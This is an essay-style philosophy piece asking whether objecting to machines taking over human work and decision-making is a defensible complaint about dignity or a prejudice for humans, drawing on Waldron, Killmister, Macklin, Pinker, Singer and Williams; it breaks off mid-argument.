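# Is the Worry About Losing Human Status to Machines a Prejudice or a Sound Ethical Objection?

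## What people mean by a loss of human status

The status objection to automation is the ethical claim that handing human activities to machines wrongs or harms people by lowering their standing, apart from any loss of income, safety or accuracy. People have made versions of it since the mid-twentieth century, usually mixed with worries about unemployment or accidents. Critics call it a prejudice in favour of our own kind.

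In its strongest plain form, the objection concerns an imagined society in which machines do everything better than people do. They grow the food, treat the sick, write the songs people like best and govern competently. Nobody is poor or in danger, and the machines make fewer mistakes than the people they replaced. But nobody needs anything a human being can do, and the machines decide what happens to people without consulting them. People have become well-kept dependants who no longer count as contributors or citizens. The objector says that comfort does not make up for this loss, because standing among others is a separate good.

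The picture doesn't settle whether the objector is right. Once the other harms are gone, perhaps nothing is left of the complaint, or only partiality toward human beings. The answer may also change when machines get the power to decide as well as the work. By the end, a reader should be able to take a particular case, such as a warehouse staffed by robots or a program that decides parole, and say whether the people in it have a complaint about their standing, about something else, or no complaint at all.

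### Two fears under one word

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the worry bluntly in *Human Indignity* (2018), which discusses a loophole in American company law that the law professor Shawn Bayern had described. Someone founds a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program determines, and then withdraws. The company now has no human members, but it keeps its legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, and in effect the program exercises them.

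A program needs no particular intelligence to use the loophole; it could be a handful of "if" statements. The earliest indignity on Yampolskiy's list is therefore that people whose governments deny them free speech or religious practice would have fewer rights than a trivial piece of software. Other indignities follow if machines become cleverer than people. People lose out "in the workplace and all other domains of human interest", and companies run by an AI can fire their human staff. Software with civil rights copies itself until human votes no longer matter, and AIs may then serve as presidents, judges, jurors and executioners. Laws written as code, too complex for human lawyers to follow, add to what Yampolskiy calls our "second-class citizen status".

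Poverty, torture and extermination come up in the same discussion, but people can object to those without calling them indignities. Yampolskiy does not distinguish between the two fears that remain, which are losing to machines at work and living under machines as leaders and judges. They feel alike because both put people below machines, but either can come true without the other. A chess program beats every human player without having power over anyone, while the company in the loophole could have power over its employees even if the program running it could not pass a school exam.

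People delegate productivity when they let machines do the work but still decide what needs doing and can change or stop it. They delegate authority when they let machines decide what others must do or will get, and those decisions stand without a person's approval. A town that buys robots to build houses delegates productivity. If it also lets a program choose which families move in, without an official approving the choices, it has delegated authority too.

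A worker dismissed by an AI-led company loses status in two ways. A machine does her job better than she did, and it was also a machine that decided to dismiss her. She may not know which of these she resents.

### Wiener, Anders and Freud

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), distinguished between machines taking over work and machines taking over decisions in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought mass unemployment was the immediate danger, but he hoped that machines would take over repetitive drudgery and leave people free for creative work, so on his view automation could raise human standing as well as lower it. He also warned that people might come to depend on machines entirely, or fall under their control, and that they would be unwise to trust decisions to something that cannot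 think abstractly and is unlikely to share any human value beyond the narrowly useful. His reasons for distrust were mostly about the quality of the decisions, so they would not apply to a machine that decided well.

The German philosopher Günther Anders came closer to a pure worry about status. In the first volume of *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956), he described "Promethean shame", the shame people feel before the machines they have made. Unlike the human body, a machine is precise and designed for its purpose. In Anders's account, people can feel this shame just by comparing themselves with machines, without losing a job or obeying an order. Promethean shame clearly illustrates the feeling behind the status objection, but it is a poor example of a wrong because it is hard to say who has done anything to the person who is ashamed.

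Sigmund Freud listed three humiliations of humanity: the discoveries that the Earth is not the centre of the universe (Copernicus), that human beings are a product of evolution (Darwin), and that the conscious self is not in control of the mind (psychoanalysis). In *Who Are You, AI?*, Fleischhacker, Ivkic and Roithmayr (2025) ask whether artificial intelligence might be a fourth, a "metaphysical humiliation" that unsettles the belief that only human beings are free and intelligent.

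Putting AI on Freud's list implies that the sensible response to the status objection is to get over it. The items already on the list are supposed to be discoveries. People who resisted Copernicus were mistaken, and their hurt pride was no evidence about the planets. The comparison fits Anders's shame quite well, as it does the discovery that a machine can write a decent sonnet. It fits the fear of machine rule badly, because accepting that the Earth moves did not subject anyone to a new authority or take away their vote. A society can also choose whether to give machines authority, for example by declining to appoint one as a judge, whereas it had no choice about whether the Earth moves.

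### Dignity as rank and dignity as worth

People who have this worry tend to use the word "dignity", as Yampolskiy did. Separating two meanings of the word makes the concept workable, though some philosophers think it useless. Inherent dignity is the equal worth that, on most modern views, every person has simply as a person. Others can disrespect it but cannot reduce it. Social dignity is the standing a person has through roles, achievements and the respect of others, and it can rise and fall.

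In English, "dignity" meant something like social dignity long before it meant the unearned worth of all persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, the newer meaning was not settled until about 1830 to 1850. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined dignity as a rank of elevation. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 used the word for the privileges of public office, and the American Declaration of Independence does not contain it. By 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could begin with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family without explaining the phrase.

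In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests that modern societies kept the old idea of high rank and gave that rank to everybody, rather than replacing it with a new, egalitarian idea. The law once recognised the dignity of dukes, bishops, ambassadors and even people with a doctorate, and dignity in this sense brought privileges and a claim to deference. Waldron borrows an image from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared us to a caste society with just one caste, and a very high one. On this view, assaulting an ordinary man or woman is something like laying hands on a prince. Chivalry might once have protected a captured knight, while a common soldier could expect abuse and probably slaughter; the Geneva Conventions now forbid humiliating and degrading treatment of either.

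Waldron contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's better-known view that dignity is a worth above all price. He observes that worth and rank call for different responses. We treasure or protect a thing of value, while we respect and defer to a person of high rank. The difference matters for the status objection because the machines in the imagined society could treasure their human dependants and protect them carefully without ever deferring to them. If dignity were only a kind of preciousness, it would be hard to say what those people lacked, but if it is a rank, they lack the deference that goes with it.

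Waldron's proposal is not the consensus. Several philosophers reject his further claim that dignity is properly a legal concept, and people invoke it just as readily in moral and political arguments. But his account of the word's history does not depend on that claim, and it explains why discussions of dignity so easily become discussions of who ranks above whom.

But a high rank has to be higher than something. The comparison may be with the past, since everyone now receives the treatment that only nobles used to get, or with the rest of creation. Waldron recalls the old idea of a great chain of being, which ranks stones below plants, plants below beasts, and beasts below humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist George Kateb holds a similar view without the theology. He credits the human species with a "stature" beyond comparison with any other,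 and calls it the highest on earth "so far".

A machine that outdid people at everything would cast doubt on the human superiority that Kateb claims only "so far." It would take nothing from the common soldiers whom the Geneva Conventions protect, unless someone used the machine's superiority as a reason to withdraw that protection. Even the chain of being supports the worry less than one might expect, because its believers ranked angels above human beings and did not think that this cancelled human dignity.

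Other philosophers cut the concept more finely. Killmister (2020), in *Contours of Dignity*, distinguishes personal, social and status dignity, and Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, illustrate each strand:

- **Personal dignity** comes from living up to norms that one sets for oneself and regards as ennobling. A nursing-home resident finds it hard to keep when her carers do not help her maintain basic decorum.
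- **Social dignity**, in Killmister's sense, comes from living up to the norms of one's community. Whoever passes round pictures of a man drunk and misbehaving lowers him in his neighbours' eyes.
- **Status dignity** comes from belonging to a category whose members command respectful treatment. A queen has it as queen, and people who ignore her title violate it.

Killmister's social strand is narrower than the broad sense of social dignity above, which also covers roles and offices such as the queen's. She counts human dignity as a case of status dignity, with "human" as the category.

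Separating the strands helps to identify what a particular grievance is about. Suppose a carpenter prides herself on earning her keep, and a machine takes over her trade. Her personal dignity suffers because she can no longer meet her own standard. If her town looks down on people without work, her social dignity suffers too. Her status dignity as a human being does not change until somebody begins to treat her as though she had less of a claim to be heard.

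### Losing what cannot be lost

The carpenter's case raises a puzzle. If no one can reduce a person's inherent dignity, a machine can't either, and the phrase "loss of human dignity" seems confused. The psychologist Steven Pinker has mocked the whole literature on these grounds. He complains that we read both that slavery is wrong because it takes away someone's dignity and that nothing you can do to a person will take it away.

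Waldron answers this with the example of a man in a slave society who is legally free but is in chains because somebody enslaved him by mistake. We can say without contradiction that he is free and that his captors must free him, because the first remark describes his legal status and the second is a demand that they honour it. Talk of dignity works the same way. Rozeboom (2021), in a review with the same title as Killmister's book *Contours of Dignity*, makes the related point that someone can violate a person's dignity and leave it fully intact.

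Killmister goes further and holds that every kind of dignity is fragile. Other people can violate it, frustrate it by interfering with the relevant norms, or in extreme cases destroy it. She gives torture and repeated trauma as examples of what can destroy personal or social dignity. Even inherent dignity may be destructible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, depending on what it rests on. It is probably safe if people have it because they have souls, but a sharp blow to the head could end it if they have it because they can reason and choose. None of this much supports the worry about clever machines, because a person who is slower than a computer can still reason and choose as well as she could before it arrived.

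The objector can therefore make either of two claims. She can say that machines lower people's social dignity. Such a loss is real, but she has to explain why it is a wrong, or a harm serious enough to count, since people often lose standing without being wronged, as when a chess champion loses a title. Or she can say that some use of machines disrespects inherent dignity. That would certainly be a wrong, but she has to show who treated whom as less than a person, and how. The fear of losing to machines at work leads most naturally to the claim about social dignity. The fear of machine rule can lead to either claim, because putting someone under a ruler is itself a way of treating her.

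### What makes an objection defensible

The fact that a loss of status hurts does not make an objection to it sound. When the rank that nobles had kept for themselves was extended to everyone, the nobles lost relative status, and no doubt many of them felt it keenly, but they had no good complaint. An objection is defensible if it gives a reason that others could accept, if the person who makes it applies that reason equally to similar cases, and if it still holds after any factual errors are corrected. A defensible objection may still be outweighed by other considerations, but those who disagree with it should answer it.

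Killmister argues that a person's dignity makes claims on others only if those claims are justifiable to them. Her example is Barry, the "Entitled Misogynist", who stakes his dignity on never being refused by any woman whose attention he seeks. Women who turn him down injure his personal dignity, in her sense of the term, but do not wrong him, because his claims are not justifiable to them. Rozeboom thinks this condition is too weak. Barry's friends share his outlook and would lose nothing by humouring him, yet they would not wrong him either if they stopped doing so. One explanation is that a norm binds nobody unless it is justifiable to everybody on whom it makes claims. This stricter test seems better here, because many people would happily humour one another in the norm that "human beings must come out on top".

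It is hard to treat like cases alike when judging a loss of status. Someone who feels degraded when one machine outworks her, but not when a mechanical digger or a faster colleague does, needs to explain the difference, and there may be one. The same is true of someone who objects to taking orders from a program but has never minded following a rulebook that no living official understands.

Yampolskiy asked whether Saudi Arabia, which had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia, would allow self-driving cars on its roads before it allowed women to drive. A footnote records that women there gained permission to drive in June 2018, after he had written the passage. This change does not affect his broader complaint that some people may end up with fewer rights than a piece of software.

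## Separating the loss of status from other harms

Complaints about automation usually mix several harms. A warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot may be worried about the rent, angry about a colleague whom the robot injured last month, and hurt that the firm told her by text message after twenty years. Only the last concerns her standing. To judge the status objection, one has to imagine every other harm removed and ask whether anything objectionable is left (the residue test).

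| Harm | What to imagine instead |
|---|---|
| Lost income | People whose work disappears keep their full pay |
| Error | The machine makes fewer mistakes than people did, and no graver ones |
| Bias | Its mistakes fall no more heavily on one group than on another |
| Unsafe systems | It injures nobody, and no intruder can take it over |
| No one to hold responsible | A known person or firm explains each failure and pays for it |
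| Lost purpose | People who cared about the work find something else they care about |

To isolate the loss of status, it helps to imagine removing the other harms one at a time and check after each whether the complaint would shrink. If the warehouse worker would be content once her rent was safe, her complaint was about money, even if she described it as a loss of status. Any complaint that remains after the other harms are removed may be a defensible objection, but the test does not show that it is sound.

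A person can lose either purpose or status and keep the other, though people easily mistake lost purpose for lost status. A retired judge may be bored and aimless while everyone still defers to her, and a man may be absorbed in a hobby that his neighbours think is ridiculous.

### Why sceptics expect to find nothing

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of more precise notions or slogans. For example, she thinks people who demand death with dignity are asking that patients make their own decisions about life-sustaining treatment. In other contexts, the word means respect for persons, confidentiality, or a ban on discrimination and abuse. She concluded that medical ethics could drop the concept without losing anything.

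Steven Pinker took up her argument in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), an attack on a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. He says that ideas of what is dignified vary with time and place, that people readily give up dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy, and that despots and religious censors have used dignity to justify repression. In his view, the Council's writers used the word to condemn "anything that gives someone the creeps".

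Neither of them was writing about automation, but their argument carries over. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Behind any appeal to dignity there is either a more precise reason, such as a violation of autonomy or a risk of harm, or no reason at all.
2. Where there is a more precise reason, it makes the case by itself, and talk of dignity adds nothing.
3. Where there is no reason, the appeal expresses distaste or repeats a slogan, and neither is a ground for objecting to anything.
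4. The status objection is an appeal to dignity from which the more precise reasons have gone.
5. Therefore the status objection only expresses distaste or repeats a slogan.

The argument uses "more precise reason" in two different senses. The first premise is true only if the phrase covers every good reason there could be. In the fourth premise, it covers only the harms that the residue test removes, such as lost pay and error. Suppose the warehouse worker's reason is that her managers treated her as someone not worth talking to. That reason is precise, and it remains after everything in the table is removed, so the fourth premise is false in her case. Even if Macklin is right that nobody needs the word "dignity", the worker could still have a complaint about her standing, which she can state without using the word.

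The same point limits a shortcut that Macklin's argument suggests, which is to delete "dignity" from a sentence and see what is lost. Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, try this on a passage about robots that help old people to maintain "independence and dignity". Without "dignity", the passage still names a benefit, independence, so the word added nothing there. But deleting a word does not remove a harm, and a complaint that can be restated without it has passed the residue test.

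Pinker rightly observes that people trade dignity for health, but this shows only that dignity can be outweighed. People trade leisure for money without thinking leisure worthless, and a patient who accepts a colonoscopy for her health would not accept the same exposure for the amusement of the staff. Pinker allows that people have an interest in being seen as dignified, and he would like hospitals to stop issuing gowns that open at the back. He then treats this interest as part of autonomy, because respecting it amounts to treating people as they wish. That seems to give people's wishes too much weight. Killmister's Barry wished never to be refused by any woman, and nobody owed him that. Deciding which wishes others must honour requires a view of how people ought to relate to one another, and the objector was appealing to such a view.

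### Loose talk of dignity in debates about AI

The complaint that "dignity" is too vague has spread from medicine to AI. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times, as a value and as a right, without defining it. A United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, links dignity to many concerns, including nudging, discrimination, criminal sentencing, surveillance and AI-assisted targeting. When the word covers so many concerns, a reader told that AI threatens dignity cannot tell which harm is meant.

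Rueda and colleagues think the word "dignity" often stands in for something more definite, such as equality, autonomy, the avoidance of harm, or the presence of human beings in a practice like nursing. It also stirs strong feelings, so campaigners can use it to rule out a technology without giving a reason. They find it striking that the argument from dignity has been so prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, given that there are several good arguments against these weapons. Because the word is so loose, writers have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly, and have done the same with sex robots. Rueda and colleagues recommend using the most concrete argument available.

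This is good advice for anyone applying the residue test, since "AI threatens dignity" could refer to the harm in any row of the table. But Rueda and colleagues leave open the possibility that something is left over. They accept that someone can violate a person's dignity without reducing it, and that AI could degrade or humiliate people by lowering their social dignity, provided that the critic specifies the harm, which an objector can try to do.

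Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, read the paper as a call to banish the word "dignity." In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), he answers that a complicated word should be qualified instead, and that "dignity" serves a practical purpose in human rights law by helping to prevent atrocities. He may be right about the law, but a word that is useful in a treaty can still be of little help in deciding whether a particular employer has wronged anybody.

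*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defends the power of the word "dignity" to end an argument, which is the feature critics dislike most. It argues that people who appeal to dignity are refusing to admit justifications that treat a person as a mere means. Most of us do want some discussions to stop there; nobody should have to hear out the economic case for slavery. But the appeal works only when it is already clear that someone is being used as a mere means, and with automation that is usually the point in dispute.

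In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) ask writers to say which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are talking about what designers intend or what users feel. Intentions and feelings can differ. For example, a firm may copy a feature that made customers in one country feel respected, but customers in another may take it as a sign that the firm cares more about the first country. So for the residue test, neither a user's feeling of humiliation nor a designer's good intentions settles whether anyone acted disrespectfully.

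### Humiliation without injury

The best replies to Macklin describe people who have suffered none of the harms on the sceptic's list and still seem to have a complaint. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who had been a cancer patient, gives one in her chapter of the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). She takes it from Miles Bore, who had written to the *British Medical Journal* in answer to Macklin. A patient understands and agrees to a procedure, her records are kept confidential, and she benefits from the treatment without coming to harm. Bore says she may still "incur and feel a loss of dignity". Dresser adds examples of how this might happen. Staff might gossip about the patient, students might come in to study her, and porters might wheel her down a public corridor past people who stare.

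Some of Dresser's examples do look like violations of autonomy, as a sceptic will point out, because the patient consented to surgery and not to gossip. But suppose the consent form mentions gossip and the patient, who needs the operation, signs it. The staff now have her permission, but they are still treating her with contempt. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that the philosopher Linda Barclay makes a similar point in a reply to Macklin. Patients are often treated as social inferiors, with rudeness and condescension, which is different from overriding their choices. For example, a doctor can obtain valid consent from a homeless man in a tone she would never use with a banker.

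Autonomy is also a poor substitute for dignity when the victim has no autonomy to violate. Ryan's *Dignity as recognition respect* (2026) discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three British infants with devastating brain damage. Doctors thought it unlikely that the infants could feel pain or anything else, yet the courts held that further treatment would be an affront to their dignity. Ryan explains these rulings by recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving a fact its proper weight in deciding how to act. The most relevant fact here is that someone is a person. She extends the idea so that people can fail to treat a patient with dignity even if the patient never notices and has no choices to override. She hopes this version will also explain what is wrong with abusing cognitively disabled people who willingly go along with it.

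Ryan admits that recognition respect does not by itself determine which facts deserve weight, so it cannot prove the courts right. Still, her cases make it hard to believe that every wrong in this area violates autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds the case of someone who freely sells himself into slavery, which few people other than libertarians would think compatible with human dignity. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews the debate that Macklin's editorial started. It finds that some critics attacked a position she did not hold, while others argued forcefully that dignity has functions beyond respect for persons and their autonomy.

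Machines can be involved in humiliations of this kind too. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) notes that an old person may feel humiliated if a care home gives her a robot for personal tasks, because it seems to mark her as less worthy of human attention. Suppose the robot washes her gently and never drops her. Whether she still has a complaint depends on why she got the robot. If residents can choose, some may prefer it to a stranger's hands, and nobody has slighted them. If the home keeps its nurses for residents with rich families and sends robots to the rest, she is right that the managers rank her lower. Her complaint is against the managers, since the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

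*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) describes a smaller indignity. A customer who wants to speak to a person faces long waits and hard-to-find contact details, then gets a chatbot message asking why he doesn't try talking to the chatbot first. The paper argues that, on one reading, this amounts to insisting that he justify himself, and so claims a status for the chatbot that it does not have. Even if he quickly gets his refund, he can reasonably resent the company for making him plead with a program.

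### The translation bureau

An invented case shows how to apply the test to work. A translation bureau employs 100 translators, and 4% of the sentences they produce contain a mistake. The owners install a program that lowers the figure to 2%, and they send all the translators home on full pay for life. The program's mistakes are no more serious than the translators' were, and no more common in one language than in another. The owners are still responsible for mistakes, as they were before. Ana, who translated there for twenty years, says that the change has degraded her.

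She has lost no income. She can't complain about the remaining mistakes on her own behalf either, because they harm the clients who rely on the translation. She can still make three kinds of complaint.

*Lost purpose.* Ana's days are empty, and she misses the pleasure of finding the right word. Full pay doesn't restore either, so purpose needs its own row in the table. We can remove this harm from the case by supposing that she takes up translating poetry for herself and finds it just as absorbing. If she is then content, she was suffering from a lack of purpose. That harm is real, but it is not a loss of standing. She would have suffered it equally if the bureau had closed because all its clients had learned foreign languages.

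*Lost esteem.* Suppose Ana loves her poetry and is still unhappy. Clients used to thank her, and younger colleagues used to ask her advice. Her neighbours used to bring her letters from abroad to read, but now they use the program. This is clearly a loss of social dignity, and it passes the residue test. It is a separate question whether the loss is an injury for which someone is accountable. That would be easier to answer if the owners had announced that the translators had never been much good, because Ana could then point to an insult and to the people who made it.

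*Lost say.* Ana used to have some influence over the work. She could query a client's wording, argue about how to render a disputed place name, and refuse a job she thought dishonest. She has lost that influence, and nobody consulted the 100 before sending them home. She would have the same grievance if the owners had given the work to a cheaper bureau abroad without asking, so it is a grievance about how owners treat staff, not about machines. The bureau as described has delegated only productivity, because the owners still decide what gets translated and can switch the program off. If the program also decided which of the 100 could come back for occasional work, with nobody reviewing its choices, the owners would have delegated authority over Ana, and her complaint would no longer be only about how owners treat staff.

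Her colleagues' reactions help to distinguish these complaints. Suppose that 30 of the 100 disliked the job and are delighted to leave. They have lost no purpose, and some may not have had much esteem to lose. But if the owners treated the staff with contempt, they treated these 30 with contempt too, whether or not any of them minded. A complaint about disrespect depends on what the owners did and not, like a complaint about lost purpose, on how each person's life has gone since.

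### Mistakes in both directions

People applying the test can count other harms as a loss of status. In 2017 Ibrahim Diallo's access card stopped working at his office in Los Angeles. A barrage of automatic messages followed, and security staff escorted him out. His line manager took three weeks to trace the dismissal to a former employee who had failed to approve an action before leaving. One commentator said that human dignity was at stake. Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues agree that being marched out like a thief can involve a loss of dignity, but they think the concept is unnecessary here, because nobody defends dismissing someone by mistake. They add that Australian employees won almost half of the unfair dismissal claims they brought between 2001 and 2015, and that AI most likely played no part in those dismissals.

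Much of Diallo's complaint, then, was about an error and a system too opaque for anyone to correct it quickly. A rough check in such cases is whether the complaint would shrink as the machine improved. If someone finds a robot surgeon degrading, but half as degrading when its death rate halves, she is worried about dying. The distinction matters because a worry about safety calls for a better machine. Someone who mistakes that worry for one about status may keep opposing machines that would save lives, or may accept an apology when the machine needs to be fixed.

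The opposite mistake is to assume away harms that in practice come with the loss of status. In the thought experiment, Ana gets full pay for life, but somebody has to keep paying it. While the bureau needed its translators, they could threaten to strike if the owners cut their wages. Once nobody needs them, they can't make that threat, and their income depends on a contract, on courts that will enforce it, and on owners who do not go bankrupt. In a real bureau, Ana might lack the security that the thought experiment gives her, precisely because she no longer counts for much.

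Low status can also cause other harms. Barclay warns that people who are regularly treated as social inferiors become more vulnerable to abuse. Even Pinker grants that degrading people can harden onlookers against them, as when the Nazis forced Jews to wear armbands, though he insists that anyone who predicts such effects from a voluntary practice should produce evidence. If he is right that degradation can have this effect, a loss of status could be worth preventing even if the residue test showed nothing wrong with it in itself. But this would be an objection to its likely consequences, and it would need evidence about automation in particular, because the armband case is poor evidence about what would happen to translators.

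A subtler problem is that the test can subtract too much. Lamberton and colleagues compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which is formed by income, education and occupation. Socioeconomic status is real, even though none of the three can stand in for the whole. They say that dignity is likewise formed by such things as autonomy, fairness and equality. If so, a critic who subtracts every failure of autonomy, fairness and equality and finds nothing left has not shown that the complaint was empty, since she may have subtracted the complaint itself. The comparison counts against removing so much that no complaint about standing could survive, but it doesn't support every status objection, because a critic can still set aside harms such as lost pay and unsafe machinery without removing anyone's standing. Taking harms away one at a time also hides their combined effect. Ana might not be bothered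 by being outperformed, or by not being consulted, and still find the combination humiliating.

It is also hard to imagine what the test requires. People told to picture a perfectly safe machine may not fully believe it is safe, so the unease they report may still be a fear of accidents. A pleasant description can instead lead them to report too little unease, because comfort is easier to picture than a slow loss of influence. Swapping the machine for a person, as with the bureau abroad, guards against the first error, since any unease that disappears with the swap had something to do with the machine. But the swap does not show whether that unease was about safety or status.

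To remove the worry that nobody answers for a program's decisions, we can imagine a manager who can explain those decisions and answer for the program's mistakes. She should not be able to overrule it, however, because if its decisions stood only with her approval, the program would no longer have the authority that people were objecting to.

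## Testing whether the worry is a prejudice in favour of humans

Suppose some of Ana's worry remains after the residue test. She has her pay and her poetry, and the program makes few mistakes, but she still finds it degrading that humans should rank below a machine. A critic can accept that her complaint is about standing and still dismiss it, arguing that she has mistaken partiality to her own species for a principle.

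Larry Page, one of Google's founders, reportedly made this charge against Elon Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. He told the jury in Oakland that Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, and that OpenAI exists because of that remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In an earlier account, which Fortune (2023) quotes, Page used the word because Musk was "pro-human", and Musk asked him which team he was on.

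Accounts of the quarrel differ. Musk testified that it happened in 2015. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* relays a New York Times report that it took place that year at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, in front of other guests. According to another report in Fortune (2023), the biographer Walter Isaacson describes the two men fighting about AI at a birthday party in 2013. Musk's version also calls for some caution because he had a stake in how the jury saw OpenAI's founding, but the argument behind the word does not depend on what was said at the party.

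### Singer's argument and the loss of a rank

Singer credits the word "speciesism" to Richard Ryder, and his own *Animal Liberation* (1975) made it famous. It means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of pages from his later book *Animal Liberation Now*, begins with human equality. People differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel, so equality would be false if it meant that people are alike. Singer takes it as an instruction about how to treat them, which is to give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. He then sees no reason to stop at the edge of the species. Jaquet, in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out the argument in premises, which come to this:

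1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
2. If they do, an animal's interest deserves as much consideration as a human being's equal interest.
3. Therefore an animal's interest deserves as much consideration as a human being's equal interest.

Jaquet imagines that Hugh, a human, gets exactly as much good from listening to Chopin as Pete, a pig, gets from wallowing in mud. A speciesist gives Hugh's interest more weight because Hugh is human. In Singer's view, racists do the same for their own race and sexists for their own sex. In each case, a dominant group regards outsiders as inferior to justify using them as it likes.

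Ana, by contrast, is complaining about her own place, and her complaint doesn't concern the interests of the translation program, if it has any. To extend the charge to her, the critic must instead compare her with groups that mourned a lost rank. When the French National Assembly abolished hereditary titles in 1790, a count who kept his lands and his safety could still feel degraded. A doctor who trained when medical schools admitted only men might feel that his profession had lost status once women practised beside him. Both men would pass the residue test, since no loss of income or safety explains what they feel.

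The critic can now argue that people who held a rank they had no right to cannot complain about losing it, however much it hurts. On this view, human beings had no right to rank themselves above everything else on earth. The status objection is a complaint about losing that rank, so it is no better than the count's complaint.

The claim that human beings had no right to their rank is open to question, but the claim about what the objector has lost is weaker. The count now had to obey the same laws as his baker, but the baker did not become his lord. Similarly, the doctor only gained colleagues. If the Assembly had instead made the nobles serfs, they would have had a good complaint, and their former serfs would have recognised it because they had made it themselves.

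The comparison therefore weakens the objection of anyone who minds losing superiority, but not of someone who minds becoming inferior. "Inferior" here has to mean lower in standing. The baker's son may turn out to be a far better lawyer than the count without the count ranking below him. Similarly, translating better than Ana does not by itself give a machine higher standing than her, however she feels about it.

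### Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

*The Human Prejudice*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams, gives the best-known defence of putting humans first. Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which human beings could matter more, though some critics assume that anyone who puts humans first must believe it does. He thinks people who feel crushed by the size of the cosmos believe they have failed a test of cosmic importance, when there is no such test. Human beings are more important *to us*, which he finds hardly surprising, since we are human. On his account, Freud's humiliations did not take away any importance that human beings had really had.

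Williams rejects the critic's charge that "she's one of us" is no more of a reason than "he's white". He replies that few racists and sexists relied on a bare appeal to race or sex once they had to defend themselves. Instead, they made false and convenient claims about the weak minds or characters of the people they excluded. We don't need such claims to treat "it's a human being" as a reason. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are or relying on a false theory about everyone else. Williams admits that a critic may take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

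He also points out that animals cannot ask for justifications or understand them, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about people of other races would already be prejudiced. This part of the defence is less secure when applied to machines, because chatbots can produce arguments on request, including arguments for their own rights, and the fact that animals cannot argue is no reason to dismiss those arguments.

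Williams then imagines visitors from space who are pleasant to look at, kind, reasonable, and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies do need them in charge. They will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of any parts of our culture that prove destabilising. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". In Williams's view, the resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species. We already use this ethical idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human, but we have never needed to spell it out because no other creature on earth could appeal to it on behalf of its own species.

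Williams challenges the collaborators by supposing that the visitors come to believe this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and could not rule out that any reluctance was self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" Musk says he asked Page much the same thing.

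Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is coherent, but that doesn't show it isn't a prejudice, since the count could have been just as coherently loyal to the nobility. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, lists several objections by the philosopher Julian Savulescu. He thinks Williams plays down the similarity to racism and sexism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also thinks Williams relies on internalism, a disputed theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about.

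Williams grants that people rightly distrust group loyalty because of the lies and violence that often go with it. He observes that most critical people seem to oppose it in dominant groups and favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, but he does not try to explain why. This is probably because solidarity helps the powerful keep others down and helps the weak resist them. If so, loyalty to humanity is suspect in a slaughterhouse owner but much less so in people whom the visitors are managing.

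That supports an objection to machines ruling people more than to machines doing work. Ana's program has no authority over anyone, so she has nobody to stand up to, and loyalty alone does not give her grounds for complaint.

Even in the managed world, the complaint may be sound without depending on loyalty to humanity. Suppose that intelligent Martians have lived among us for centuries and that the visitors manage them too. The Martians could object in the same words as we do. If their objection is as good as ours, both are sound because we and they live under rulers nobody chose, and the appeal to humanity is mainly useful for rallying support. This version of the objection also applies equally to similar cases, as a defensible objection must.

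### Kagan on persons

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) offers a different defence against Singer's charge, which he had long found compelling but came to doubt. Jaquet reconstructs Kagan's criticism as a dilemma about the phrase "like interests".

"Like interests" might mean interests that matter equally to the well-being of those who have them. But suppose two people are equally miserable in prison, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. Many of us think the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more, so equal interests do not always deserve equal weight. Alternatively, "like" might mean alike in every morally relevant way. A speciesist can accept that like interests in this sense deserve equal weight, because she thinks species is morally relevant. Singer would be assuming that species is irrelevant, which is what he set out to prove.

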